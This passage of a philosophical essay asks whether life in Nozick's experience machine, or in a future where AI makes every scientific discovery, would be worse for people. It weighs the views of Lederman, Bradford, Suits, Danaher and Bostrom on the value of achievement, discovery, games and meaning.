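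Silverstein gives two explanations of why life in the experience machine might seem obviously worse for the person living it, even if it isn't. One is that people confuse well-being with other kinds of value. Such a life might be ugly, or unworthy of a human being, and still be good for the person living it. Nozick dealt with moral worries by letting everybody plug in, but he couldn't remove worries about ugliness or unworthiness in the same way. The philosopher James Griffin insisted that he wanted contact with reality because it would make a better life *for him*. Silverstein answers that people can't reliably tell which kind of value they are responding to.

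The other explanation, which Silverstein takes from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, is that people gradually come to want for its own sake whatever has tended to make them happy. Deception usually ends in suffering, so they learn to hate being deceived. They also learn not to pursue happiness too directly, since people who think of nothing else seldom find it. Both lessons are useful in ordinary life but not in the experience machine, where deception never ends badly and pursuing happiness directly works. People still recoil from the machine because of what they have learned, even though it would be good for them.

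Silverstein also claims that if all our wants grew out of happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us. This seems wrong. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, draws a comparison with evolution. People may value certain things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce, but that wouldn't show that reproduction is what makes their lives good. The comparison doesn't refute Silverstein's more modest claim that our judgment might be wrong in so strange a case. Bramble responds by asking which judgments about well-being we can still trust. If a judgment's origin in past experience is enough to discredit it, hedonists need to explain why the judgment that pleasure is good isn't discredited too.

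Sharon Hewitt, who now writes as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, raised a different doubt. Readers who are told to assume that the machine never breaks down may still react as if it could. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, argues that a fair test has to explain in concrete detail why the usual practical worries don't apply. For example, it might describe machines that have run for five centuries without a fault, and a meeting with some contented users. She thinks people may then feel less negative about plugging in. Researchers have since used surveys to test how far such worries, or a simple preference for the familiar, explain why people refuse to plug in.

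### Two lives that feel the same

Eden Lin revises the argument so that it no longer asks people whether they would plug in. He thinks the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't settle the matter. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) sets out his argument, in which A and B have exactly the same experiences throughout their lives, but B is in an experience machine, and nobody outside cares about B or depends on him.

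1. A has more well-being than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A does not have more well-being than B.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

Nobody in this version has to leave a family or trust a strange machine. The first premise is also directly about well-being, so Silverstein's complaint about the word "matters" doesn't apply, though his explanations of our intuitions still might. The Internet Encyclopedia reports a similar objection from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer to a version in which A writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries. A contributes to the world and B doesn't, so we may think A's life is morally better and mistake this for its being better for A.

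We can check for that mistake by changing the example so that A helps no one. Suppose that A lives alone on an island, studies the birds and burns his notebooks before he dies, while B has the same experiences but his birds don't exist. Anyone who still thinks that A's life went better for him can't be giving him credit for helping others. But the difference between the two lives may now seem slight. Bramble thinks that Nozick's objection is weaker when we compare lives with identical experiences, because he finds it much easier to believe that such lives are equally good than that plugging into the machine halfway through a life would be best for the person.

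Another objection, known as the freebie problem, is that A's life offers reality without any loss of pleasure. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of hedonism should still choose to be A, in case hedonism is wrong. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that make people choose between the two lives. The objection is weaker against Lin's argument, because he asks which life is better. The near-certain hedonist can choose A's life and still believe that the two are probably equally good.

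Even if Lin is right, his argument doesn't show how much reality is worth. A person might prefer A's life when both men average 3, but prefer B's as soon as B averages 4. Nozick's original question was harder because it set reality against a great deal of extra pleasure. That reality has some value is therefore easier to defend than that it outweighs a large gain in happiness, and a defender of the scenario could accept the first claim while denying the second.

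### Which of Nozick's reasons apply to the scenario

The mildest variant, in which people live comfortably in the real world, has little in common with life in the tank. Their friends and surroundings are real. They have characters that the people around them can know and judge. They also aren't confined to a man-made world, since they can look at the stars and read what the machines have discovered about the stars.

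Nozick's remaining reason, that people want to do things, still has some force. In 1989 he described the contact with reality he valued as exploring it, responding to it, altering it and creating something new. People living in comfort can do all of these on a small scale, by planting an orchard or bringing up a child, but machines design the medicines and find out what dark matter is. How much people lose depends partly on how much achievement is worth, and we can't work that out from the experience machine alone.

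Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Experience Machine* quotes another of Nozick's ideas that bears on this variant. Elsewhere in the 1974 book, he suggests that people give meaning to their lives by shaping them according to an overall plan. Someone who sets out to walk the whole coast of Europe has such a plan even if machines grow her food, while someone who drifts from one pleasant day to the next has none, although everything around him is real.

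People can also be deceived outside the experience machine. Nozick's later book describes a man who is proud of his art and happy with his family, but never finds out that his friends and critics only pretend to admire his work, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. Machines designed to please people could put a man in the same position by praising every picture he painted.

Drugs and brain stimulation vary more in how far Nozick's reasons apply to them. The Conservative's *Nozick and the Experience Machine* notes that the German philosopher Friedrich Paulsen anticipated Nozick in 1889. Paulsen imagined a drug like opium that gave joyful dreams and harmed nobody, and doubted that even a hedonist would praise its inventor. All of Nozick's reasons apply while the dreams last. A drug that only lifts the mood leaves people in the real world with their friends, and they can still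 act. But they may lose feelings that suit their situation, a point the Internet Encyclopedia makes about a similar imaginary pill. Nozick wanted this too, since he thought important emotions should fit the facts. A man who feels blissful at his brother's funeral knows what has happened, but his feelings don't fit it. Pearce's gradients of well-being would partly meet this objection, because the man would at least feel worse at the funeral than at a wedding.

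Nozick objects to constant bliss from an electrode because the person does nothing and may no longer be anyone in particular, even if they believe nothing false.

A lifelong simulation like Nozick's is open to all his objections, but designers could avoid some of them. Bramble suggests that a machine might offer its user better options and let her choose among them, instead of playing her a recorded life. If she runs into a burning house that she believes is real, she has shown courage, even though there is no house. She would then have a character, which Nozick said a person in the machine lacks. Designers could also connect people to the same simulation, so that two friends climbing an unreal mountain were really talking to each other. Nozick thought a shared illusion might be less objectionable than a private one, but he still objected to it. His objection would be weaker if the friends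 knew the mountain was unreal and climbed it as a game, since nobody would be deceived.

People who grow up in a simulation might never want anything else. If so, a desire theorist has no obvious reason to say that the illusion makes their lives worse. Nozick has a reason, because he thinks contact with reality is good for people even if they don't want it. Bramble agrees that people who would happily plug into the experience machine seem to be making a mistake, and concludes that the machine is as much a problem for desire theory as for hedonism.

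### The result machine and research on request

The result machine comes closest to the scientific half of the scenario. Suppose a chemist could find a malaria drug in ten years. With the result machine attached to her tank, she would experience ten years in the laboratory and a real drug would appear outside. If she asked a sufficiently capable AI for the drug instead, she might have it in a week and could spend that week at the beach. In both cases the patients recover and she hasn't done the chemistry. If the result machine leaves out something she wanted from her work, so does the AI.

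The likeness is weaker in what she believes and in how much the result depends on her. In the tank she thinks she found the drug, while at the beach she knows she didn't, so she has no illusion but misses the thrill of finding it. Nozick's machine produces only what *she* would have produced, so a chemist who would have given up after a year gets nothing. The AI's results depend on its own ability, so a child who made the same request could receive the same drug.

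With the result machine, she at least chose to cure malaria, much as a patron chooses what to fund. Automated science removes even that connection between her and the cure, because the machines also choose the questions and would have found the drug if she had never been born. But it leaves her a real life outside the tank, with nothing false in it and ten years to fill.

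## What people would lose if machines made every discovery

The chemist at the beach has her malaria drug and ten free years, but she didn't find the drug herself. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, considers what people like her would lose. The essay first appeared on a colleague's blog in 2025, and his college's magazine, *Life & Letters*, republished the first part in 2026.

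Lederman grew up thinking of scientists as heroes and of discoveries as the great prizes of life. He compares research to polar exploration. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, a month before Robert Falcon Scott, and after that nobody else could be the first. Worthwhile scientific discoveries are scarce in the same way, so if machines make all the remaining ones, people can no longer lead lives of discovery. If making a discovery is good in its own right, that would be a permanent loss for humanity.

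Even in mathematics, there may be few discoveries left for people to make. Machines could never prove every theorem, because there are infinitely many, but most of those theorems are of no interest to anyone. A person who wanted to be first would need a theorem that people care about, that a human brain can prove, and that much faster machines have not already proved.

### Fleming and the alien

Lederman rejects the argument because he no longer thinks discovery is good in its own right. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, since his work still saved an enormous number of people. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, whether that is the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem.

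The example shows that being first in the universe adds little to a life. But it doesn't show that only the results matter, because Fleming still finds penicillin himself, without the alien's help.

A better test would keep the results the same and change only who does the work. Suppose a girl adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 by noticing that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on each make 101, so the fifty pairs make 5,050. Her twin sister asks a machine, which explains the method so well that she understands and enjoys it just as much. Mathematicians have known the method for centuries, so neither girl is the first to find it or has helped anyone. By Lederman's standard, they have gained the same. I suspect many people would say that the girl who worked it out herself has something extra.

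Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, also used aliens to question the importance of being first. His essay *Joy in Discovery* (2008) retells a story in which a physicist, out walking with his girlfriend, tells her that he is the only man in the world who knows why the stars shine. Yudkowsky sees no reason a discovery should be worth less because somebody else already knows the answer, and in an infinite universe somebody probably always does. He concludes that anything you don't understand is still there for you to discover.

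On this view, even if machines had discovered everything, each person would have as many mysteries left to solve as before. Yudkowsky makes one exception for the joy of telling your civilisation something it didn't know, which each discovery offers only once. He suggests that hope of this joy may keep people working on one problem for years. An unsolved problem also has the advantage, he suggests, that nobody can give away the answer. Automated science would remove both the hope and this advantage. One reader of the essay replied that he could no longer enjoy computer adventure games because he couldn't resist looking up the solution online whenever he got stuck. Amateur scientists might have the same trouble if a machine could answer any question in a second.

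### Difficulty and competence

Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement explains what the first twin might have that her sister lacks. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, uses examples to show that achievement takes both difficulty and competence. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but reaching the top by helicopter isn't. Tying a shoelace is an achievement for a man with one arm. Competence matters because people sometimes get unlikely results by pure luck. A blog post about her theory, *the intrinsic value of achievements* (2017), gives the example of a lottery winner, who bought the ticket but didn't win through skill. An achievement can still involve some luck, and Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an achievement.

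In *The Value of Achievements* (2012), Bradford argues that the value of an achievement can't come entirely from its result, which she calls the product. This contradicts Lederman's conclusion about discovery. The product doesn't have to be worth anything in itself, since being on top of a mountain is of no use to anybody. Her explanation is a form of perfectionism, the theory that it is good for people to exercise the capacities most characteristic of human beings. She counts among these the will, which difficult tasks exercise, and reason, which competent work exercises.

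One objection to Bradford's theory is that it makes washing all your clothes with a washboard an achievement. Bradford accepts this, but says people usually have better things to do. She also points out that many people bake bread or brew beer when they could easily buy better, which suggests they value difficulty for its own sake.

If Bradford is right, the first twin has gained something that her sister hasn't. But Bradford's theory also limits what people would lose in the scenario, because Everest would be just as hard to climb if machines did all the research. Bradford thinks an achievement is even more valuable when its product is valuable, and people would lose that added value when machines find the cures. They might also attempt fewer hard things once they didn't need to. Whether games and chosen projects could make up for that is a separate dispute.

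Thomas Hurka, whose book *Perfectionism* (1993) did much to revive the theory, values goals more highly when they take a long time and bring many smaller goals into one plan. A ten-year search for a malaria drug ranks very high by this measure, far above most pastimes.

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call the loss of opportunities for achievement at work an "achievement gap". They judge an achievement by the value of the result, the person's part in causing it, the effort and time they put in, and how freely they took it on. Automation tends to reduce the first three. For example, the programmers of AlphaGo, the machine that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, built a remarkable player but didn't think of its moves. The builders of an automated laboratory would have the same weak claim to its discoveries.

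People might do better on the fourth measure. Most people now work because they need the money, whereas in the scenario, anyone who took on a hard task would have chosen it.

People may first lose the parts of work they like best. Ranjit, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* that the tasks workers associate with happiness or a sense of agency may be disproportionately exposed to AI. This matters most during the transition, because full automation would take away the dull tasks too.

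### Duede on creativity within a discipline

Bradford's examples are mostly of individuals. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2025) writes about whole fields of research. He defines disciplinary creativity as the creative use of a field's own expertise to solve a problem that its experts value. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 in pairs is creative, but having a computer add them one at a time isn't.

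Computers needn't displace this kind of creativity. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They worked out how to reduce the infinitely many possible maps to a finite list of configurations, then had a computer check every one. Duede regards the proof as an example of mathematical creativity, because the computer only carried out the mathematicians' plan.

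His contrasting case is the cap set problem. A grid with eight dimensions and three positions along each has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and the problem is to choose as many as possible without any three lying in a line. In 2023 researchers gave the problem to a language model trained to write code, with no special training in mathematics. The model wrote short programs for deciding which points to choose first, a checker scored the results, and the best programs went back to the model for improvement. After about a million rounds the system had found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

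Duede thinks this was probably creative, but not *mathematically* creative. Only the checker contained anything about cap sets, and the researchers could use the same system on quite different problems. He expects such methods to solve many problems that people couldn't, but also to change and perhaps diminish the value of pursuing science.

The cap set case is better evidence that machines can bypass a field's expertise than that people lose anything valuable when this happens. It also depends on the model's lack of mathematical training. A model trained on mathematics might use the field's own methods. The creativity would then be mathematical again, but mathematicians would be no better off, because they wouldn't be the ones exercising it.

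People don't always regret losing a skill to machines. Lederman describes William Shanks, who in 1873 published 707 digits of π calculated by hand, almost 200 of them wrong because of a mistake at digit 527. Shanks then spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers, which a machine of the 1940s could have produced in a day. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't mourn calculation by hand. This example is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians who gave up calculating still had theorems to prove.

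### Helping other people

Lederman treats service as a separate good. He defines service as work that meets other people's significant needs or wants, such as nursing or teaching. He thinks that service, unlike discovery, is clearly good in itself, and that it makes the lives of those who do it go better. If machines met every important need, people would lose this good. Lederman accepts that this would be a real loss but denies that it would make the world worse overall.

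One of Lederman's reasons is that most work is bad. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" about leaving his job, cycling to Tibet and back, and spending his time reading philosophy. The post started a movement among overworked young Chinese. Lederman also asks what could be more narcissistic than regretting the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

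This second argument shows that we shouldn't want diseases to continue, but a doctor could be delighted that malaria had gone and still have a less worthwhile life than before. The argument is also weaker for fields where slower progress does little harm. Patients would die waiting if we left malaria to human researchers, but hardly anyone would suffer if we left cap sets to human mathematicians, so it isn't narcissistic to want machines to stay out of that part of mathematics.

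Readers of Karl Marx disagree about whether he thought people need to be useful to one another. In Leiter Reports' *On dreading the AI future*, Lederman cites notes from 1844 in which Marx says that a producer enjoys knowing that his work has satisfied another person's need. On Lederman's reading of the notes, full automation would stop people from fully realising their nature. The philosopher Brian Leiter replies that Marx's lasting ideal was work that people *want* to do, not work they must do to meet material needs, so automation could free people to realise their nature, depending on who controls the machines.

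Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, is much more pessimistic than Lederman. In a 2026 essay for Compact, he predicts more science but few or no scientists. He thinks this would be a great loss even if the science were excellent, because we have always wanted our institutions to produce scientists as well as results. He also borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's idea that some states of mind come only as by-products of aiming at something else. A surgeon gets a sense of purpose because he believes he is healing the sick, and he couldn't get it by operating just to feel purposeful. If Conti is right, people can't keep a vocation by carrying on with work that no longer makes a difference.

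But Conti goes too far when he says that vocations end as soon as machines do the work better. An average surgeon knows there are better surgeons, but he still has a vocation because they can't treat everyone. He would become unnecessary only if there were enough better machines to treat every patient.

Lederman compares his feelings to what he saw in Val Camonica, an Alpine valley in Italy where his wife's family lives. The local dialects, which young people there no longer speak, have words for every stage in the life of a chestnut, once a staple food. The old people grieve for this loss, but they don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He expects to grieve in the same way for work that needs doing, in a world that may be much better without it. He told a reader that he wanted to show that much of the hostility to even the best automated future is personal grief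 rather than a well-founded belief that it would be worse.

The comparison shows that people can reasonably grieve a loss even when the world has improved, but it can't show that automation would improve the world. The old people of the valley can compare life with and without enough food because they have lived both. Their grandchildren also found other useful work, which people in the scenario would not.

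### Wolf and Metz on a meaningful life

Some philosophers distinguish a meaningful life from a happy one. According to Susan Wolf, people have meaningful lives when they are actively engaged in things they love and those things are worth loving. A bored surgeon doesn't meet the first condition, and a man who happily devotes himself to counting his bathroom tiles probably doesn't meet the second.

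People living in ordinary comfort could meet both conditions by caring for their friends, playing music or trying to understand the stars. Someone kept in constant bliss by an electrode would not, because they wouldn't be engaged in anything.

Thaddeus Metz's theory is harder to satisfy. As Hammerton reports it, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Bostrom concedes that people in a post-instrumental world would fail this test, since their efforts would be redundant. But he asks why it wouldn't be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates what is good. He offers his own theory, on which this can be enough, though Hammerton notes that he doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals.

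The basic scenario doesn't fail Metz's test so completely. A woman who sits with a dying friend still produces something of value when machines do all the chemistry. In a post-instrumental world, however, a machine might comfort the friend better. Whether the woman then passes the test depends on whether it requires only that the comfort came from her, or also that her friend is better off than if she had stayed at home.

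Scientists also get less credit under the stricter standard, because it counts only how much sooner they made a discovery than someone else would have. If somebody else would have discovered penicillin ten years after Fleming, he contributed ten years of cures. A human researcher who made a discovery one minute before a machine would have contributed only one minute of its benefits.

### Weighing pleasure against achievement

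Suppose that people do lose some achievement in the scenario but gain pleasure. The simplest way to compare the two is to add them:

V = H + kA

In the equation V = H + kA, V is how well a life goes, H is its pleasure minus its pain, A is the amount of achievement in it, and k is how many units of pleasure one unit of achievement is worth. A person is better off in the scenario if their gain in H is greater than k times their loss in A. For a hedonist, k is zero, so any gain in H is enough.

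In the hedonist example, the researcher had a total of 240 units of pleasure and the comfortable man had 320. Suppose that her career gives her 20 units of achievement, and that he gets 5 from learning the cello. He has 80 more units of pleasure and 15 fewer of achievement, so his life is better if k is below 80 ÷ 15, or about 5.3. If k is 2, her life scores 280 and his 330, but if k is 8, hers scores 400 and his 360.

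But most people aren't researchers. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 10 are researchers and k is 8. Each researcher who moves to the comfortable life gains 80 units of pleasure but loses achievement worth 120, and so is 40 units worse off. The other 990 people have dull jobs. Each gains 160 units of pleasure by giving up work and loses 3 units of achievement, worth 24, and so is 136 units better off. In total, the researchers lose 400 units and everyone else gains 134,640.

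In this town, the researchers' lives would get worse, but Lederman would be right that the change was good overall. People who write about the end of discovery tend to be scholars with unusually rewarding work, so they may overestimate what others would lose. But I chose the numbers, and the change could be bad overall if ordinary jobs involved much more achievement than I assumed.

Nobody knows what k is, either. Hammerton makes a similar complaint about *Deep Utopia*, in which Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for a lack of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other.

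A more basic objection is that we shouldn't be adding at all. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be much more fun than science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was probably possible but said he would make sure never to take such pills. Someone who takes one needn't believe anything false, so the pill avoids one of the usual objections to the experience machine.

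Yudkowsky argues that full value requires both something real and someone to enjoy it. He wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screen in a closed room if no one saw them. The pill has the opposite fault because it supplies the enjoyment without a discovery.

One way to represent this is to multiply the two goods instead of adding them. On a scale from 0 to 10, the researcher might score 3 for pleasure and 6 for achievement, while a man who lives on discovery pills scores 10 and 0. If we add the scores with k set at 1, he beats her by 10 to 9. If we multiply them, she has 18 and he has 0. An extra unit of pleasure is then worth 6 to her and nothing to him, so pleasure can't make up for lost achievement at any fixed rate.

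Strict multiplication is hard to believe, because it makes a pleasant swim worthless to anyone who has achieved nothing. Yudkowsky's more moderate claim is only about *full* value, so the swim can still be worth something.

Yudkowsky says that for a scientific discovery to have value, it must be genuine and a person must take joy in it. A machine's proof with a delighted human reader would meet both conditions, so someone who accepts his claim might not object to automated science. Yudkowsky has a further reason to object, because he also cares whether people reach their happiness through their own efforts.

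## The case that games, appreciation and chosen projects would be enough

Yudkowsky wants people to reach happiness through their own efforts, but in this scenario machines supply nearly everything that human effort used to produce. People who share his wish would need something else to work toward. They could adopt a goal or set up an obstacle just to have something to strive for, as a woman does when she rows across the Atlantic instead of flying. Bostrom calls this having an artificial purpose.

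The philosopher Bernard Suits defended lives of this kind in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants work and then dies in the winter. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes a passage in which Suits defines prudence as giving up something good, such as leisure, only when something better, such as survival, requires it, and trying to reduce such sacrifices to zero. If the ants ever succeeded completely, they would have nothing left to be prudent about, and Suits wanted to know what they would do then.

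### Golf and the four elements of a game

Suits thought people in such a future would play games. His *The Elements of Sport* (1973) lists four elements of a game: a goal, the means of reaching it, rules and an attitude.

In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole in the ground, which someone who had never heard of golf could do. The permitted means are strokes with a club. The rules forbid easier ways, such as carrying the ball down the fairway and dropping it in. The golfer accepts these rules because she wants to play golf, and there would be no golf without them. Suits shortened this to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

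The attitude separates players from people who are stuck with doing things the hard way. Hurka's half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* describes a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a mechanical harvester. He isn't playing a game, since he would much rather use the machine. If somebody gave him one and he still used a scythe because he enjoyed it, he would be playing a game. In the scenario, everyone could leave the work to machines, as the farmer could once he had the harvester.

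Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, pointed out that a golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, from several hundred yards away, in as few strokes as possible, and that she does this as efficiently as she can. Putting the ball in by hand wouldn't achieve her goal, because the goal includes using a club. This makes games unusually safe from automation, since even a robot that played better than she does couldn't play her round for her.

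Suits thought people play games in order to use abilities that ordinary life doesn't call for. A good golf swing, for example, is useful only in golf. Hurka explains why using such abilities might be good for the player. Like Bradford, he thinks difficulty has value, and he offers a rough way to measure one kind of difficulty. Each goal a person achieves is worth 1 unit, plus 1 more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals are therefore worth 7. If instead four small goals serve two middling ones, two each, and the middling ones serve a single large one, then the small goals are worth 1 each, the middling ones 3 each and the large one 7, for a total of 17.

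A good game of chess has this kind of structure, and so does the search for a malaria drug. Hurka's sum doesn't depend on what the large goal is, so a chess player and a chemist with equally elaborate plans get equal scores. People who have only games left can therefore still score well, but the sum also leaves out the drug's benefit to patients. Hurka claims only that playing good games is one of the things worth doing for their own sake.

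### Suits's Utopia

Suits went further and called a life of playing games the "ideal of existence". His argument starts from an imaginary Utopia where, as Yorke (2019) explains in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, machines respond to people's thoughts, so people can have anything just by wanting it. The Utopians have no immoral desires. All knowledge is already available to them, so research is as unnecessary as farming.

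Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* describes how the people in Suits's utopia eventually tire of travelling, talking and lounging on beaches. One man decides to build houses by hand, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Others return to scientific research, although they could ask for the answers. By Suits's definition, they are all playing games. The carpenter's goal is a house, but he accepts a rule against ordering one by telepathy so that he can do the carpentry. The scientist chooses to work out the answers, like someone who does a crossword without looking at the solutions.

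In this future, a former researcher could choose a question that machines had already answered, avoid looking at the answer and work on it for ten years. The work would still be difficult, and if she succeeded, she would understand the answer. But she wouldn't be the first to know it, and nobody would be waiting for the result.

Conti's argument about surgeons seems to count against her, since he thinks people can't get a sense of purpose by doing something just to feel purposeful. But games are at least a partial exception. In the 1973 paper, Suits imagines a man called Jones who wants to get from A to C before Robinson does, without going through B. Smith, who is going to C for a concert, can't see the point, because B is safe and on the quickest route. Jones has no particular interest in being at C, but he still tries his hardest to get there first. People can evidently take up a goal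 for the sake of the activity and then really care about reaching it, at least for a short time.

Suits believed a game could be the main concern of a whole life. In the 1967 paper, he gives the example of George, a golfer so devoted to the game that he leaves his wife and six children destitute. George's example shows that golf can fill a life, but the harm to his family makes it a weak argument for living that way.

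The step from Utopia to the ideal of existence is weaker. Suits reasons that people would turn to games if they had no need to do anything, so games must be the best thing in life. Hurka is unconvinced and thinks many other activities and states have comparable value. Suits's argument relies on removing every other activity, but even in Utopia, being the only activity left wouldn't make games the best one. People living in ordinary comfort would also still have children to bring up and friends to visit, which are neither games nor jobs.

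Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, argue that Suits contradicts himself by saying that games need inefficiency but defining it in a way that seems to leave none in Utopia. In the definition, which Yorke quotes, efficiency means using as little as possible of a *limited* resource. If nothing is limited, building a house by hand is no less efficient than wishing for one, so a rule against wishing doesn't rule out a more efficient method. A defender of Suits could reply that time is still limited. A man who will live to 120 uses up some of his life on carpentry, so wishing is more efficient for him. This reply wouldn't apply to people who lived for ever.

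Yorke's own objection is that nobody today can judge the Utopians' games. Suits thought they would be quite unlike ours. But if people who have never needed anything would play games too strange for us to imagine, we have no reason to believe that those games make up the ideal life. This is less of a problem for the basic scenario, in which people have to fill eighty or a hundred years instead of eternity, and chess and the cello might well be enough for that.

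### Finding out that it is only a game

Suits had doubts of his own. Early in *The Grasshopper*, as Mitchell recounts, the grasshopper describes a recurring dream in which everyone alive is playing an elaborate game without knowing it. Carpenters think they are just doing carpentry, and philosophers think they are just doing philosophy. When he persuades them that they are only playing, they cease to exist.

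He returns to this fear at the end of the book. The Utopians decide that a life of nothing but games is "scarcely worth living". Some of them persuade themselves, and then others, that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers. Eventually they ban the computers. In time, everybody believes that carpentry and science are vital, and games are once again what people do between serious tasks. According to Yorke, an unpublished piece by Suits turns this story into a cycle. People in a golden age are so bored that they adopt rules to make life hard. Their descendants forget that anyone chose the rules, and work until they have escaped hardship and are bored again.

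Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) describes the ending as a choice between delusion and oblivion. The philosopher Deborah Vossen looks for a third possibility in the experience of being "in the zone". An absorbed player isn't bored and probably doesn't wonder during play whether the game matters. But the Utopians' trouble starts when they think about their lives as a whole, and a player can still do that after the game.

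Suits gives a better answer in his 1973 paper. He thought that work is good mainly because it gives people the time and means for things that are good in themselves, and observed that people used to reverse this by justifying play as preparation for work. A cure for malaria, for example, is valuable largely because of what people do with the years it gives them. If nothing they do in those years is worthwhile unless it is useful for something else, it is hard to see why the cure matters so much.

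The Utopians might accept all this and still be unhappy. A carpenter who values his Sunday chess games might not want a life of nothing but leisure. In the dialogue, the grasshopper's disciple Skepticus says that people want to be part grasshopper and part ant. A life made up entirely of games would leave out the work that the ant represents.

### Danaher's two utopias

John Danaher, who helped to describe the achievement gap, wants people to have lives of play without work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always notice, and that society should hasten the end of work. He thinks that even people who enjoy their jobs should hate them, partly because incomes are unequal and working through online platforms is insecure.

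But he is much less optimistic about machines taking over the rest of life. He lists five threats: machines block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise people's attention, manipulate them, and turn them into recipients of benefits who no longer change anything themselves.

Danaher considers two ways to reduce these threats. The first is a cyborg utopia, in which people would combine their bodies and minds with machines to stay relevant. A mathematician with the right implant might follow proofs that no unaided brain could, and perhaps find some of her own. Danaher takes this idea seriously but thinks it carries practical and ethical risks that make it less attractive than it first looks. It also fits awkwardly with his case against work, because people who had to keep upgrading themselves to remain useful would face much the same pressure they had escaped by leaving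 their jobs.

John Danaher prefers a virtual utopia, in which people give up trying to stay relevant in the "real" world and live instead in virtual worlds that machines maintain. In a talk described on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), he had suggested that games and the virtual might be the best hope of solving the crisis of meaning he expected automation to cause. According to Vector's review of *Automation and Utopia*, he now claims that this choice would let people keep their agency, allow different people to live in different utopias, keep society stable, and preserve a meaningful connection to the world outside.

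Danaher argues that much of what people call reality is already virtual, and that much of what they call virtual is real. A chess player checkmated on a screen, for example, has really lost, just as she would have on a wooden board. Choosing virtual games can sound like volunteering for Nozick's experience machine, but the two differ. The machine gives a person the false belief that she has won, whereas players in a virtual tournament know where they are and can actually win.

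A utopia of games would therefore give people something to achieve and make them active again. It seems less helpful against Danaher's other three threats. People who spent their days in worlds maintained by machines would still depend on systems they didn't understand, and whoever designed those worlds would be well placed to capture their attention and manipulate them.

### Bostrom's five answers

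Bostrom defends a life in which even less depends on human effort. His defence has five parts, each offering something to people the earlier parts don't satisfy. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander retells the argument as a series of answers to people with stricter and stricter ideas of what counts as cheating.

Bostrom begins with pleasure, which is enough for a hedonist. Someone who finds bliss empty may want a richer experience that includes things worth appreciating. Machines could give her the literary judgement of a critic like Harold Bloom and let her spend centuries with great books, or with scientific truths that other minds had found. Bostrom isn't sure whether she would eventually run out of art, but he suggests that she could adjust what she finds interesting and notice ever finer differences. He compares such a life to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules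 but keeps producing new patterns.

Some people may not want to spend all their time appreciating things, and Bostrom can offer them activity for its own sake. Alexander's example is a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the paper, drinks tea, walks the dog, plays snooker and reads Jane Austen by the fire. His life isn't very exciting, but he is probably happy, and nobody accuses him of wireheading.

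People who miss drama and the possibility of failure can take on artificial purposes. A woman can set out to climb Everest even though a machine could put her on the summit in an instant. Being put there would not count as climbing it, just as Bradford's helicopter ride does not. Hammerton adds that the AI could design the challenges and match them to people's improved abilities.

The climber may still complain that nobody needs her to reach the top. The last part of the defence, social and cultural ties, gives her people who care whether she does. In one version, a friend arranges to be sad unless she succeeds, so that climbing the mountain helps somebody. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and it does create a problem just so that she can solve it. He thinks it would be more natural to play for a team that one's community cares about, as footballers do in the World Cup.

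Rituals and promises are less contrived than games. No robot can fast on Yom Kippur for a believer, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. Like a round of golf, these acts can't be automated because *who* does them is part of what they are. But unlike golf, they also matter, or once mattered, to someone other than the person doing them.

None of the five parts will satisfy a person who wants to improve the lives of many living strangers in a way that nobody has set up for her benefit. Alexander admits there may be no answer for her, but points out that most people don't revolutionise society now. That sets the standard too high, because people can help many strangers without revolutionising society. A bus driver does so every morning when she gets sixty people to work who would otherwise have to walk.

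Hammerton's complaint about weighing one good against another applies to the whole list. Suppose a nurse loses her job because machines have cured her patients, and in return she gets bliss, Bach's music, games of snooker, a climb up Everest and Easter celebrations. Whether her life is better depends on how much each of these is worth compared with being needed on the ward, and we can't work that out by making the list longer. Hammerton imagines Bostrom replying that he never meant to go into the technical side of value theory. That may be fair to the book, but without some view about the weights, a reader can find all five parts attractive and still not know whether they are enough.

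### Predictable sport and places without rescue

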